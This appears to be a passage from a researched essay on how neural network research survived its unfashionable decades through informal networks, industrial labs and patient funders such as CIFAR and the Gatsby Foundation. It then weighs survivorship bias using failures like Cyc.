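In the 1970s, researchers used neural networks mostly to study brains and minds. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how the connections between two sheets of nerve cells arrange themselves so that neighbours in one sheet connect to neighbours in the other. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States studied memories that can recover a whole pattern from part of it. Olazaran found that such work held up better in Europe than in the United States. In Britain, even Lighthill had approved of computer models of the brain.

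Japan had its own research community, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari did not need American funders to approve of their subject. Fukushima worked in the laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster, where he designed the Neocognitron, a pattern-recognition network modelled on the visual system, which he published in 1980. Amari developed the mathematics of neural networks at the University of Tokyo. When LeCun searched that French library, Japanese papers were almost the only recent work he could find.

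Widrow kept the same mathematics but called it "adaptive filtering", and engineers used it to cancel echoes and clean up signals in telephone lines and modems. Others called their work statistical pattern recognition, which LeCun thinks sounded more serious than "perceptron". These researchers kept their jobs, but a student who wanted to learn about neural networks would hardly have known to look under those names.

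Geoffrey Hinton moved from one research post to another. After a degree in experimental psychology and a year as a carpenter, he started a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins. His professors kept telling him that he was wasting his time, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*, and he remembered a shouting match every week. He then held research posts at Sussex and at the University of California, San Diego. From 1980 to 1982, according to a Honda Foundation career history, he worked at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge. He did not join a computer science faculty until 1982, when Carnegie Mellon hired him.

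Some researchers gave up on neural models. David Marr, who had published influential ones of the brain around 1970, came to think that neural explanations were missing something, and moved to a kind of vision research that was closer to symbolic AI. Others stayed but had little contact with anyone who could use their results. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, Grossberg argues that his articles of 1967 to 1972 introduced a model that the physicist John Hopfield used in 1984 and got the credit for. Priority disputes are common in science, but they are more likely when people working on the same problem don't read each other's work.

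### The La Jolla meeting and the San Diego group

Anderson and Hinton suspected that many of these people were doing much the same work without knowing it. In 1979 they organised a small, informal meeting in La Jolla, San Diego. The papers from it became Hinton and Anderson's book *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* (1981).

They also invited people who were not neural network researchers. Scott Fahlman and Jerome Feldman worked on semantic networks, a respectable part of symbolic AI in which each node stands for one concept and links stand for relations, such as "Clyde is an elephant". If the elephant node fails, the program loses the concept. Hinton proposed representing each concept as a pattern of activity across many units, so that losing one unit would do little harm. He presented this as a radically different way of building a semantic network, although it was really a neural network,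 so psychologists and AI researchers could discuss the idea in terms they already accepted.

In 1981 Rumelhart and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing group in San Diego. Olazaran lists 16 members, including psychologists, a linguist, computer scientists and Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Some of the most important members had come from symbolic research. Rumelhart had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and a collection of symbolic AI papers edited by Minsky, and had based his own work on the collection. He turned to neural networks when he had trouble using symbolic structures to explain the flexibility of ordinary reasoning. Converts like Rumelhart already had tenure or good prospects of it, and their work reached psychologists who would have ignored an outsider.

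Members of the group and a few others met about once a year from 1981 to 1984. Feldman described these meetings as very tough but supportive, and called the participants "a small kind of revolutionary cell". In 1986 the group published two volumes that introduced most newcomers to the subject.

Hopfield brought physicists into neural network research. In 1982 he showed that a network of simple units with connections that are the same in both directions behaves like a collection of atomic magnets. Each unit keeps switching in response to its neighbours until the network settles into a stable pattern. If the stable patterns represent memories, the network can recover a complete memory from a damaged version. Physicists had studied such magnets for years, so they could start work at once. Hopfield told Olazaran that they took his paper seriously partly because he already had a good record in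 physics. One textbook author estimated that by early 1986 Hopfield and his first converts had brought in about a third of the people in the field.

### An invisible college

Sociologists of science call a group like this an invisible college, meaning researchers at different institutions who exchange drafts, methods and students through personal contact rather than a formal organisation. Such groups tend to break up once they have more than one or two hundred members, according to work by the sociologist Michael Mulkay that Olazaran discusses. The neural network group reached that size in about 1986.

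That year Carnegie Mellon held the first Connectionist Models Summer School, where students spent time with the people whose papers they had been reading. Others followed in 1988, 1990 and 1993. A workshop at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986 attracted 160 people, compared with 60 at a similar meeting in California the year before, and the organisers had to turn people away. Widrow had heard about it by chance. When a speaker mentioned his work from 1963, Widrow realised that nobody in the room knew who he was and raised his hand to introduce himself. He said it felt like a family reunion with people he had never met, and he went back to neural networks.

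Snowbird became an annual workshop, run mostly by Larry Jackel of Bell Labs. The first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) drew about 750 people to Denver in 1987. The journal *Neural Computation*, edited by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, began publishing short papers in 1989. Between conferences, researchers shared news of papers, meetings and jobs on the Connectionists mailing list, run from Carnegie Mellon.

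By one count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In a 1990 survey of 700 of them, about 34 per cent had come from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from physical science and 18 per cent from computer science. Only 5 per cent had come from psychology and cognitive science, where much of the field had kept working in the 1970s. Three quarters had entered the field since 1984. Most of them therefore had another discipline to go back to if neural networks went out of fashion.

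### What the meetings did for LeCun and Bengio

LeCun started his doctorate almost alone. His engineering school gave him a fellowship, an office and the use of its computers, so he needed only a supervisor. He found Maurice Milgram, who did not work on neural networks but thought LeCun looked clever enough and agreed to sign the papers.

In 1985 LeCun met Sejnowski and Hinton, who had come to France for workshops. He also met people from Bell Labs who later hired him. LeCun had published an early relative of backpropagation in French, and Hinton, who was also working on backpropagation, could follow the mathematics even if he couldn't read all the words. Hinton invited him to the 1986 summer school and let him give a talk, though LeCun was still a student. There LeCun also saw photocopied chapters of the San Diego group's unpublished volumes and became friends with Michael Jordan, a young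 member of that group who spoke French.

The contacts soon led to jobs. LeCun went to Toronto in 1987 to work for Hinton, who had just moved there, and joined Bell Labs in October 1988. He took with him a program for simulating neural networks. He had begun it with Léon Bottou, a student who had come to him because LeCun was the only person in France working on the subject. There was no standard software, so anyone else who wanted to try LeCun's ideas would have had to spend months writing code first.

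Yoshua Bengio joined the same circle a few years later. After a doctorate in Montreal, he spent a year with Jordan at MIT and another at Bell Labs, and became a professor at the University of Montreal in 1993. According to Fortune (2019), the AI community then ignored neural networks for years. Bengio could keep working on them because he had a permanent university post and could take his own students.

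Jürgen Schmidhuber did not depend on this circle. He worked in Munich and, from 1995, at an institute in Lugano that had been set up by the Dalle Molle Foundation, the Swiss body that had taken in AI researchers in the 1970s. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network that can retain information over long sequences and later became standard in speech recognition and translation. The paper appeared in *Neural Computation*, so even a group outside the main circle benefited from a journal whose reviewers understood the subject.

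### Reading digits and cheques at Bell Labs

In 1984, a settlement with the US government forced AT&T to give up its local telephone companies. Its assets fell from about $152 billion to $34 billion, and managers at Bell Labs, its research arm, moved away from open-ended research. This was an unpromising time to start on neural networks, but *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* (Law, 2023) shows how the group that Jackel and Richard Howard founded in 1984 used a practical problem, handwriting, to justify its work.

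The US Postal Service supplied thousands of images of handwritten ZIP codes. Contractors at the State University of New York worked out how to cut each code into separate digits, and the researchers removed stray marks and made the digits the same size. In 1988 the group's first network got 6 per cent of the digits wrong. LeCun's version reached 5 per cent in 1989 and 3.4 per cent in 1990. The group estimated that people got 2.5 per cent wrong.

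LeCun's design, the convolutional network, uses the same small set of weights all over the image. If an image has 256 pixels and each of a layer's 256 units connects to every pixel, the layer needs 65,536 weights. A filter covering a five-by-five patch of pixels needs only 25, because it reuses them at every position. It also recognises a stroke wherever the stroke appears, while the fully connected layer would have to learn to recognise it separately in each place.

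Cheques were harder to read because people run digits together. The Bell Labs system considered many ways to cut the written amount into digits, used a network to score each piece as a digit, and searched for the sequence of cuts and digits with the best total score. LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner also worked out how to train the whole system at once from cheques labelled only with the correct amount, so nobody had to mark where each digit began and ended. By the time *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) described the system, it was in commercial use and read several million cheques a day.

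Useful products made the research easier to defend. Development engineers asked the group for its methods, and AT&T bought a large computer and designed special chips. Law points out that clerks still did some of the work. In 1993 the ZIP code reader could handle about three quarters of handwritten codes and passed the rest to the clerks. That was good enough for a business, because a machine that reads most of the mail saves money even if people have to read the rest. A research group trying to build a general theory of vision would not have had such an easy standard to meet.

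### A rival from the same department

The support vector machine, which displaced neural networks, came partly from LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs. Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes, Isabelle Guyon and Bernhard Boser developed it there in the first half of the 1990s.

In its simplest form, a support vector machine separates two groups of examples with a straight boundary and makes the gap between them as wide as possible. Each example x has a label y of +1 or −1, and the method finds weights w and an offset b such that y(w·x + b) is at least 1 for every example. The gap is then 2/‖w‖ wide, so the best boundary has the smallest ‖w‖. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel allows curved boundaries too.

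This problem has a single best solution, and standard methods find it. A neural network trained by backpropagation can reach different solutions depending on its starting weights, and nobody could prove much about which one it would reach. Researchers also took up Bayesian networks, which represent the probabilities that link one fact to another. LeCun saw Bayesian networks become part of machine learning at Snowbird, the workshop that had brought neural network researchers together, after Jordan suggested inviting some leading Bayesian network researchers. The workshop thus helped some neural network researchers leave their field.

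LeCun thinks researchers were wrong to drop neural networks for techniques with neater theory. He told Tom Mitchell that neural networks worked very well but became a subject of mockery. He has an obvious interest in that account, and a method that gave the same answer every time had real advantages for a researcher with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer. Still, banks were using a neural network to read cheques in large numbers, so reviewers could hardly claim that the approach didn't work.

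### What happened when AT&T broke up

In 1995 AT&T decided to split itself up again, which divided the cheque-reading project among three companies. The engineers who had turned the research into products went to Lucent Technologies, along with the Bell Labs name. LeCun and other researchers stayed with AT&T at the new AT&T Labs. NCR, the subsidiary that built the cheque-reading machines, became a separate company and received the patents on convolutional networks, although according to LeCun nobody there knew what a convolutional network was.

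LeCun became head of a department in 1996 and decided it would not work on neural networks. He spent about five years with Bottou and others on DjVu, a format that compresses scanned pages for the internet. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* reports that he called these years a "black period" and joked with fellow believers about a "deep learning conspiracy" that would one day win people over.

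The machines kept reading cheques, but commercial success had protected the research only while the researchers, engineers and patents belonged to one company. A safety researcher whose methods and data belong to an AI company could lose access to them in a similar way.

AT&T Labs did not stay secure either. *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (The Star-Ledger, 2004) reported that it later lost some 200 scientists, nearly half its core research staff. LeCun had left early in 2002 to return to neural networks. He spent 18 months at NEC's industrial laboratory in Princeton, which was also in difficulty, and became a professor at New York University in 2003. He celebrated with champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

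### Rejected papers and a new name

By then neural network researchers had begun to regroup. Hinton had spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a computational neuroscience unit at University College London before returning to Toronto, according to a biography from the University of Toronto. From 2004 he directed a programme on neural computation for CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, which brought him together with LeCun, Bengio and others. They set out to revive interest in neural networks among machine learning researchers, who still rejected most of their papers.

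In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a network with many layers, which they called a deep belief network, again in *Neural Computation*. The first layer learns common patterns in unlabelled data, such as strokes in images of digits. Its output becomes the data for the second layer, which learns patterns among the strokes, and so on. Once every layer has been trained this way, further training uses the correct labels to adjust all the layers together. The paper gave researchers a reason to look again at deep networks, which many had believed impossible to train well.

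The result that helped bring people back to neural networks relied on a stage of preliminary training that turned out to be unnecessary for many tasks. LeCun recalls that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng of Stanford were all obsessed with it. They later found that backpropagation could train a deep network from the start if they used units with a simpler response, scaled the signals carefully and applied a few other tricks.

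The group also began to call its subject "deep learning", because "neural net" invited ridicule. They defined the new term broadly as training a system with several non-linear steps. In 2007 they proposed a deep learning workshop at NIPS, a conference that had begun 20 years earlier with a focus on neural networks, but the organisers turned it down. The group held a "pirate" workshop anyway with CIFAR's money, and hundreds of people came.

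LeCun says that from about that time, enough people were interested in neural networks that a paper on them might go to reviewers who knew something about the subject. This took longer in computer vision. LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper to a 2012 vision conference on a network that labelled every pixel in an image with the kind of object it belonged to. The network matched or beat the best existing results and was 50 times as fast as the runner-up. Neither these results nor the better name persuaded the reviewers. All three reviews were very negative, and one reviewer asked why anybody would learn features that could be designed by hand. The machine learning conference ICML, where reviewers knew the methods, accepted the paper.

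### Which supports were cheap?

Much of what held the group together cost little. Photocopied chapters, a mailing list and a new name took some time but almost no money, and Milgram's signature let LeCun start a doctorate. Even the Snowbird workshop was fairly inexpensive. If each of the 160 people who attended in 1986 spent $1,000 on travel and lodging, which is only a guess, the total was $160,000, less than two researchers' pay for a year at the $100,000 apiece assumed earlier for DEC's engineers.

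Salaries were the main expense, and somebody had to pay them for many years. Hinton went through three temporary posts before Carnegie Mellon hired him, and a later lean period continued for a decade after Bengio got his chair. Employers often wanted something other than neural networks, such as research on human psychology, better television or cheaper cheque processing. This made them less sensitive to fashions in AI, but it left researchers exposed to changes in their employers' plans, as LeCun found in 1996.

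Researchers also needed sponsors for data and computers. The Postal Service collected the digits, contractors and researchers prepared them, and AT&T paid for the computer. LeCun had the idea of a convolutional network in Toronto and tested it there on characters he had drawn with a mouse, but he needed the data and computers at Bell Labs to show that it worked on strangers' handwriting.

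## Who paid for unfashionable AI research, and why?

Several foundations, a Canadian research institute and the US Navy paid for neural network research when few others would, and most of them mainly wanted to understand brains and minds. The System Development Foundation had more than $60 million to give away in the 1980s, though only part of it went to this research. In 1998 the Gatsby Charitable Foundation gave £10 million for a unit in London. CIFAR, the Canadian institute, probably spent much less and paid mostly for researchers to meet. These funders were often patient, but none seems to have given more because others were giving less.

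### Patience and timing

A patient funder supports people or a theme for many years without requiring early results. A counter-cyclical funder maintains or increases its funding when other money for the field falls. A foundation that makes ten-year grants only when the shares it owns are high is patient but will start nothing new in a slump, while a ministry that doubles its one-year grants during a slump is counter-cyclical but not patient.

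A funder can become more important in a slump without spending more. Suppose it gives a field $5 million a year, about 5 per cent of the total, while everyone else gives $100 million. If the others cut back to $50 million, its share rises to 9 per cent.

Neural networks were out of fashion in the early 1980s while AI as a whole was booming, so a funder could back unfashionable research at a time when other funders were also spending on AI.

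### The System Development Foundation

This foundation's money came indirectly from the US Air Force. The System Development Corporation (SDC), later a contractor in DARPA's speech programme, began in 1956 as a non-profit offshoot of the RAND Corporation and grew on Air Force contracts it did not have to compete for. In 1969 it wanted to become a for-profit company. According to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, officials objected that taxpayers had in effect paid to start the business. As a compromise, the non-profit became a foundation that owned most of the new company. The foundation had to pay the Treasury $4 million and spend the rest of its wealth on research in SDC's old fields.

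For 11 years the foundation could give away almost nothing, because its wealth was in SDC shares. It planned to sell them to the public in December 1972, but the stock market fell after President Nixon announced that the bombing of Hanoi would resume. Market conditions also defeated attempts in 1973 and 1976. In 1974 the foundation gave 50,000 shares each to Stanford, Berkeley, the California Institute of Technology and RAND, but the shares paid almost no dividends and the recipients could not sell them openly. Only Stanford found a way to free up money at once. The foundation therefore did little for American AI groups during the 1970s, when some of them badly needed another sponsor.

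Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982) reported that the foundation received more than $60 million from the sale of SDC to the computer company Burroughs in December 1980. Charles Smith, who had worked at the Department of Energy, ran the grants. The trustees wanted to add to other funders' work, so they held seminars to find out who was already paying for what. They chose eight fields, including neuroscience, robotics, computational linguistics, unconventional computer designs and computer music. They preferred important projects that seemed unlikely to get money elsewhere, and Smith sometimes helped applicants rewrite a proposal for the National Science Foundation or the Defense Department instead.

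Smith himself approached Geoffrey Hinton. He was looking for speculative projects that would either fail or take many years to succeed, according to a magazine profile quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015). The story appeared some 30 years later and describes Smith as working for the corporation, not the foundation, so it may not be exact, but it fits the trustees' preference for neglected work.

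The foundation's timing was good for brain research. In January 1982 the Salk Institute (1982) asked Smith for five years of support for Francis Crick's theoretical work on the nervous system. It argued that government cuts had left little money for such research and that very few foundations could appreciate the work. The institute had an interest in saying so because it was applying for money, but its request suggests that some scientists saw the foundation as a replacement for lost public funds.

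The System Development Foundation closed at a bad time for AI as a whole. SNAC's *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)*, an entry in a directory of archives, lists over $11 million in grants in the first year and $25 million committed over the next five years. By 1984 the foundation had committed half its resources, and it stopped encouraging new proposals. The trustees had always meant to close it early because they thought concentrated spending would have more effect. It closed on 30 June 1988, when the expert-systems market was collapsing and DARPA was cutting its AI budget.

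The trustees did honour their promises, giving RAND about $7 million to manage grants that continued after the foundation closed, some of them probably until 1993. It is unclear how much of the foundation's money reached neural network researchers. It also funded work in other fields, such as the mathematician Michael Waterman's search for patterns in molecular biology, according to the catalogue entry for its annual report (System Development Foundation (1986)).

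The Sloan Foundation, whose founder had run General Motors, supported the study of the mind across several disciplines, and work on neural networks was one result. According to Golden Goose Award's *Awardees*, Donald Norman, an early leader in cognitive science, used Sloan money to bring together young scientists from computer science, physics and neuroscience. Hinton was one of them, and he, David Rumelhart and James McClelland went on to lead the San Diego group's work on neural networks. The sum and terms of the grant are unclear.

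### The Navy and the brain

The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons with modest grants in the 1960s. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, it and the National Science Foundation paid McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton to model human thinking, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. One early result was a neural network model of how people recognise letters and words.

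*Cognitive and Neural Sciences Division 1988 Programs* (Vaughan, 1988) says the Office of Naval Research chose projects for their scientific merit, the researcher's competence, the facilities available and relevance to Navy needs. The last criterion resembles DARPA's demand for mission relevance, but the Navy could find a use for a great deal of psychology and biology. Research on how people learn might improve the training of sailors. Research on hearing, some of which used artificial neural networks, might help sonar operators recognise submarines. One group of projects, "Computation in Large Neural Networks", studied how large numbers of nerve cells process information so that engineers could copy the method in electronics.

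Most of the division's work was basic research. Specialists in each subject managed it, so a psychologist applying for money could deal with another psychologist. DARPA, by contrast, took up neural networks only once they were popular again. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described DARPA's plan as a two-year "seed grant" programme.

The Navy gave grants to Rosenblatt in the 1960s and to the San Diego group more than a decade later, but those grants don't show whether its support was steady in between.

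### What CIFAR paid for

CIFAR started its first AI programme during a boom, in 1983, the same year that Britain's Alvey Programme and DARPA's Strategic Computing began. In a CIFAR article, Hinton says he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. The fellowship let him continue his research while teaching at Toronto.

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). CIFAR chose fellows to work on a broad question, without asking each for a separate project. The fellows kept their university jobs and met regularly. They included psychologists, physicists and neuroscientists as well as computer scientists. Every few years CIFAR decided whether to continue the whole programme.

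A five-day summer school in Toronto in August 2007 is an example of this. The timetable in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists Hinton teaching an efficient way to train networks with many layers, a year after he and his colleagues had published one, and Bengio speaking on deep networks. It also lists talks by Bruno Olshausen on what scientists did and did not know about biological vision, and by Hugh Wilson on what happens when each eye sees a different picture. Students could learn the new method from one of its inventors and ask vision scientists whether brains did anything similar.

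The programme seems to have been cheap. *AI in Canada*, a web page, puts the annual budget at roughly one million Canadian dollars but gives no source. If 25 fellows had shared that equally, which is only a guess, each would have received 40,000 dollars. That would cover travel and help support a student, but not pay a professor's salary. Universities paid the salaries of Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun.

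Hinton has said the programme was very successful in bringing neural network researchers together when their approach was unpopular. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* credits the programme with pioneering deep learning. Organisations that support successful research have an interest in telling such stories. But the summer school did take place, and the institute also paid for the 2007 "pirate" workshop.

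The programme's first renewal, in 2008, is the best evidence of CIFAR's patience. By then the fellows had published promising results but had not won over most of their colleagues. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a neural network was slightly better than the established method at the part of speech recognition that analyses sounds. Hinton recalls in an interview that Google had put the neural network method into a product by 2012 (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). That year two other students of his helped win over many more researchers with AlexNet, a network for recognising images. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists later renewals in 2014, 2019 and 2025, but those were much easier decisions.

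CIFAR probably did more to speed up the recovery than to keep anyone in the field. By 2004, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had long been working on neural networks and had university posts. They would probably have continued without the programme, but with fewer students and fewer chances to compare results.

### The Gatsby unit in London

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit opened at University College London in 1998 with Hinton as its head. Times Higher Education reported that the Gatsby Foundation, a charity set up by the science minister David Sainsbury, would give it £10 million over ten years for basic research, and that the unit was expected to employ 100 scientists. But it stayed much smaller. A description copied in 2005 on neuroinf.pl's page *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* lists four faculty members, seven postdoctoral researchers, 12 students and three support staff.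 Divided among those 26 people, £1 million a year is about £38,000 each.

The gift's flexibility mattered as well as its length. Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience* explains that the money is flexible and covers researchers, shared facilities, support staff and overheads, an arrangement the foundation had already used for a plant science laboratory in Norwich. The unit's scientists could therefore change direction without writing a new grant proposal. A scientific advisory board oversees the unit's research, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*.

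The foundation wanted to know how the brain computes. Hinton shared this aim and was modest about the technology, telling the journalist Helen Hague that most artificial neural networks had "less intelligence than the bit of a slug that smells things". After he returned to Toronto in 2001, the foundation kept funding the unit under Peter Dayan. The unit had opened near the low point of AI conference attendance, so the foundation's money arrived when AI research needed it, although the timing was probably accidental.

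### Dalle Molle's institutes

Angelo Dalle Molle was an Italian industrialist who invented the liqueur Cynar, according to Idiap's *Our History*. He believed that computers should serve people and was interested in how they might handle meaning, an attractive subject in Switzerland, which has four national languages. In 1971 he created a foundation in Lugano for linguistic studies, according to the Dalle Molle Foundation's *The Foundation*. Its first institute, ISSCO, opened in 1972, a year before the Lighthill report. When researchers left Britain after the report, the foundation could offer some of them work.

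It is harder to establish how much the foundation helped Donald Michie. He credited individuals and companies with rescuing some machine learning research, without naming the foundation.

Dalle Molle wanted creative research free of university bureaucracy, according to USI's *Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence*. But IDSIA, the institute he founded in Lugano in 1988, also needed a good deal of public money, and five years later the local government considered closing it. The official Mauro Martinoni recalled that IDSIA was well regarded in the rest of Switzerland but not locally, and that meeting two of its researchers, Luca Maria Gambardella and Carlo Lepori, made him more hopeful (USI, 2023).

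Dalle Molle's gift had started the institute, but it needed public institutions to keep going. It joined two new local ones, a university and a college of applied sciences, and had 130 staff by 2023. Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of long short-term memory, arrived two years after the threat of closure.

### How the terms compared

| Funder | Length of commitment | Size | Source of money | Who decided | Freedom given |
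|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Development Foundation | Grants of several years; closed in 1988 | More than $60 million across eight fields | Sale of a software company | Trustees, advised by outside experts | Agreed projects |
| Office of Naval Research | Support in several decades, perhaps with gaps | $40,000–50,000 grants to Rosenblatt | US defence budget | Specialist staff | Projects with some use to the Navy |
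| CIFAR | Renewals after four to six years | Perhaps 1 million Canadian dollars a year | Governments and donors | The institute, on a proposal from researchers | Fellows pursued their own research |
| Gatsby | Ten years at first, later extended | £10 million at first | A supermarket family's fortune | The foundation | A flexible budget for a whole unit |
| Dalle Molle | Open-ended, with public help | Unclear | An industrialist's fortune | The founder | Independent institutes |

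Gatsby offered the most security, because its money paid salaries and came with few restrictions for ten years. CIFAR's money had nearly as few restrictions but would have been little use to anyone without a job. A funder with little money could reasonably copy CIFAR if the researchers it funded had permanent posts. Otherwise, it would do better to pay a few of them proper salaries.

The source of a funder's money affected whether it could support research in a slump. The System Development Foundation's wealth depended on one software company, whose shares it could not sell when markets were weak. Funders whose money came from groceries or liqueur depended little on how AI was doing. Anyone who supports AI safety research from shares in AI companies could face the same problem as the Foundation.

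### Did they see what others had missed?

Most of these funders had different goals from the agencies that had lost interest in neural networks. The Navy wanted better training and sonar, Gatsby wanted a theory of the brain, and Dalle Molle wanted machines that understood people. None of them had to predict that neural networks would recognise photographs or translate languages. Even if the networks had never done anything useful, the Gatsby unit could still have justified its budget by explaining how animals learn.

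The System Development Foundation came closer to looking for neglected ideas, but it spread its money over eight fields. CIFAR has the best claim to have recognised a promising idea, since Hinton and his colleagues told it exactly what they hoped to revive. But the programme covered perception and the brain as well as computing. The institute had known Hinton since the 1980s, so it may have been backing him more than his method.

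### What patience costs

The System Development Foundation's trustees at first asked for every document about every proposal. By December 1982 they had given up, because the documents were too numerous and technical. They relied instead on confidential reviews by experts, which was sensible but made it hard for them to notice if researchers in a small field were judging each other's work too kindly.

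The foundation later hoped to hold symposia in all eight of its fields to assess progress, but dropped some of them after consulting researchers. One computational linguist argued that a retrospective was premature in such a new field and that the money would be better spent on new work. The linguist may well have been right, but grant recipients are not the best judges of whether the results should be reviewed. Confidential papers in the foundation's archive stayed closed until the end of 2008.

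Patient support also tends to go to people with connections. Most applications to the foundation began with a recommendation from someone who already knew the foundation. Hinton believes that a connection also saved his doctorate at Edinburgh. His father and his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, were both Fellows of the Royal Society, and Longuet-Higgins would have found it embarrassing to get rid of him. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if his networks did not work within six months, and when the time ran out he asked for another six. A student with the same ideas but without that connection might have had to stop.

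Failing work can also look much like work that will eventually succeed. In a 1973 talk in Edinburgh, Hinton described a network that drew a capital I by first drawing a T and then adding a stroke at the bottom. To do this, it had to pause one task, finish another and resume the first where it had stopped. Nobody knew how to train such a network, so he specified by hand what each group of units should do at every step. His audience could not see why he bothered, since an ordinary program could do the same thing easily. A funder at the talk would have had no good reason to think this research was worth another 30 years of support.

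A review every few years, like CIFAR's, limits how long a bad idea can get funding. This worked for CIFAR's fellows because they had a striking result by 2006, two years before their first review. But a review in 1976, four years after Hinton started his doctorate, would probably have ended his funding.

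## How far can the neural network comeback be trusted as a lesson?

The neural network comeback shows that a small group with patient support can keep a method going until conditions improve, but not that such support makes a comeback likely. Other projects with patient backers never recovered, while machine translation revived largely through newcomers. Cheap graphics processors and large datasets also explain much of the timing. Studies of interrupted research grants give firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that even short funding gaps drive junior researchers out, mainly from laboratories that depend on one grant.

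### Counting the failures

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from successes because the failures are out of sight. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have given many interviews about the years when neural networks were out of favor, but few journalists look for people who spent those years on an idea that failed.

Suppose that 40 AI research programmes went out of fashion, and that 30 of them had patient funders. These numbers are invented.

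| | Programmes | Came back | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient funder | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| No patient funder | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Of the 40 programmes, 10 per cent of those with patient funders came back, as did 10 per cent of those without. A historian who interviewed only the leaders of the four that came back would learn that three quarters of them had patient funders, and might conclude that patience works, without learning that three quarters of all 40 programmes had patient funders too. Someone deciding what to fund needs to know how often programmes with patient funders succeed, which can't be worked out from the successful programmes alone.

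The same four comebacks would also fit quite different conclusions, so nobody can tell whether patience helped without counting how many of the failed programmes had patient funders too. If 36 of the 40 programmes had patient funders, 8 per cent of those came back (3 of 36), compared with 25 per cent of the rest (1 of 4), and patience would look harmful. If only ten had patient funders, the rates would be 30 per cent (3 of 10) and 3 per cent (1 of 30), and patience would look very valuable.

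Real failures are hard to count. More than a quarter of the British AI researchers Fleck identified could not be traced, and they may have been the most likely to leave. Mark Holmes, a public health professor at the University of North Carolina, made a similar point about recent American cuts to science, telling INDY Week that researchers who never get to make their breakthrough "just disappear".

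### Three cases that belong in the count

Douglas Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday common sense for computers, had nearly everything people credit for the return of neural networks. It had a succession of sponsors and a stubborn leader who cared little about research fashions. Its staff wrote rules such as "every animal with a backbone has a mother", from which the program could infer that a particular dog had a mother. Lenat expected that, with enough rules, Cyc would read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

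That never happened. According to an essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Cyc had about 30 million assertions after 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Spending averaged $5 million a year, several times what CIFAR may have spent on its neural network programme. Lenat repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was close.

Liu argues in the abstract of *Cyc* that secrecy and insularity at Lenat's company made matters worse. The company kept its inference engine private, and around 2017 it closed the free version of Cyc it had offered since 2002. Neural network researchers, by contrast, published their methods and tested them on data that others could use. Liu's explanation is plausible, but if Cyc had worked, people might now praise the same isolation as independence. Marcus is more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* and credits Lenat as the first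 to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

Computers designed for logic programming had generous backers too. Japan's trade ministry planned to support the Fifth Generation project for ten years. In the United States, DARPA helped pay for the Connection Machine, whose maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after that money ran out (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*). Hooker counts both among the machines that favoured logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. Programmers still use logic programming, but the hardware built for it has not come back.

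Machine translation came back, though not mainly through the people who had lost their funding. The ALPAC panel of 1966 had recommended more support for basic research on language and for tools to help human translators, but the US government cut machine translation funding sharply anyway. Some groups kept writing translation rules, but the method that transformed the field came in the late 1980s from IBM researchers who had worked on speech recognition.

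To translate a French sentence *f*, the IBM program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is the probability that somebody would write *e*, and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that *f* would be the French version of *e*. The program estimated the first from a large amount of English text and the second from documents that exist in both languages, such as the debates of the Canadian parliament, so nobody had to write a grammar of either language.

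Machine translation did benefit from patient funding, but the funding was for speech research. IBM had supported statistical work on speech for years, and the same mathematics turned out to suit translation. A funder who had kept the translation groups of 1966 together might only have paid for 20 more years of work on rule-based systems.

Neural networks had patient support and came back, but Cyc and the logic machines also had patient support and did not. Machine translation came back with little such support. None of these cases is a programme that lost its funding and never recovered, which may be the most common outcome, and historians seldom write about such programmes.

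### What became of failed companies

Companies are easier to count than research programmes because they leave records when they close or change hands. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) analyses 914 AI companies from the past 70 years. 动察Beating, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, compiled the data, and the business site Huxiu republished the analysis in December 2026. The compilers searched industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, research reports and databases of defunct companies for firms that had mattered in each wave of AI, so obscure failures are probably missing.

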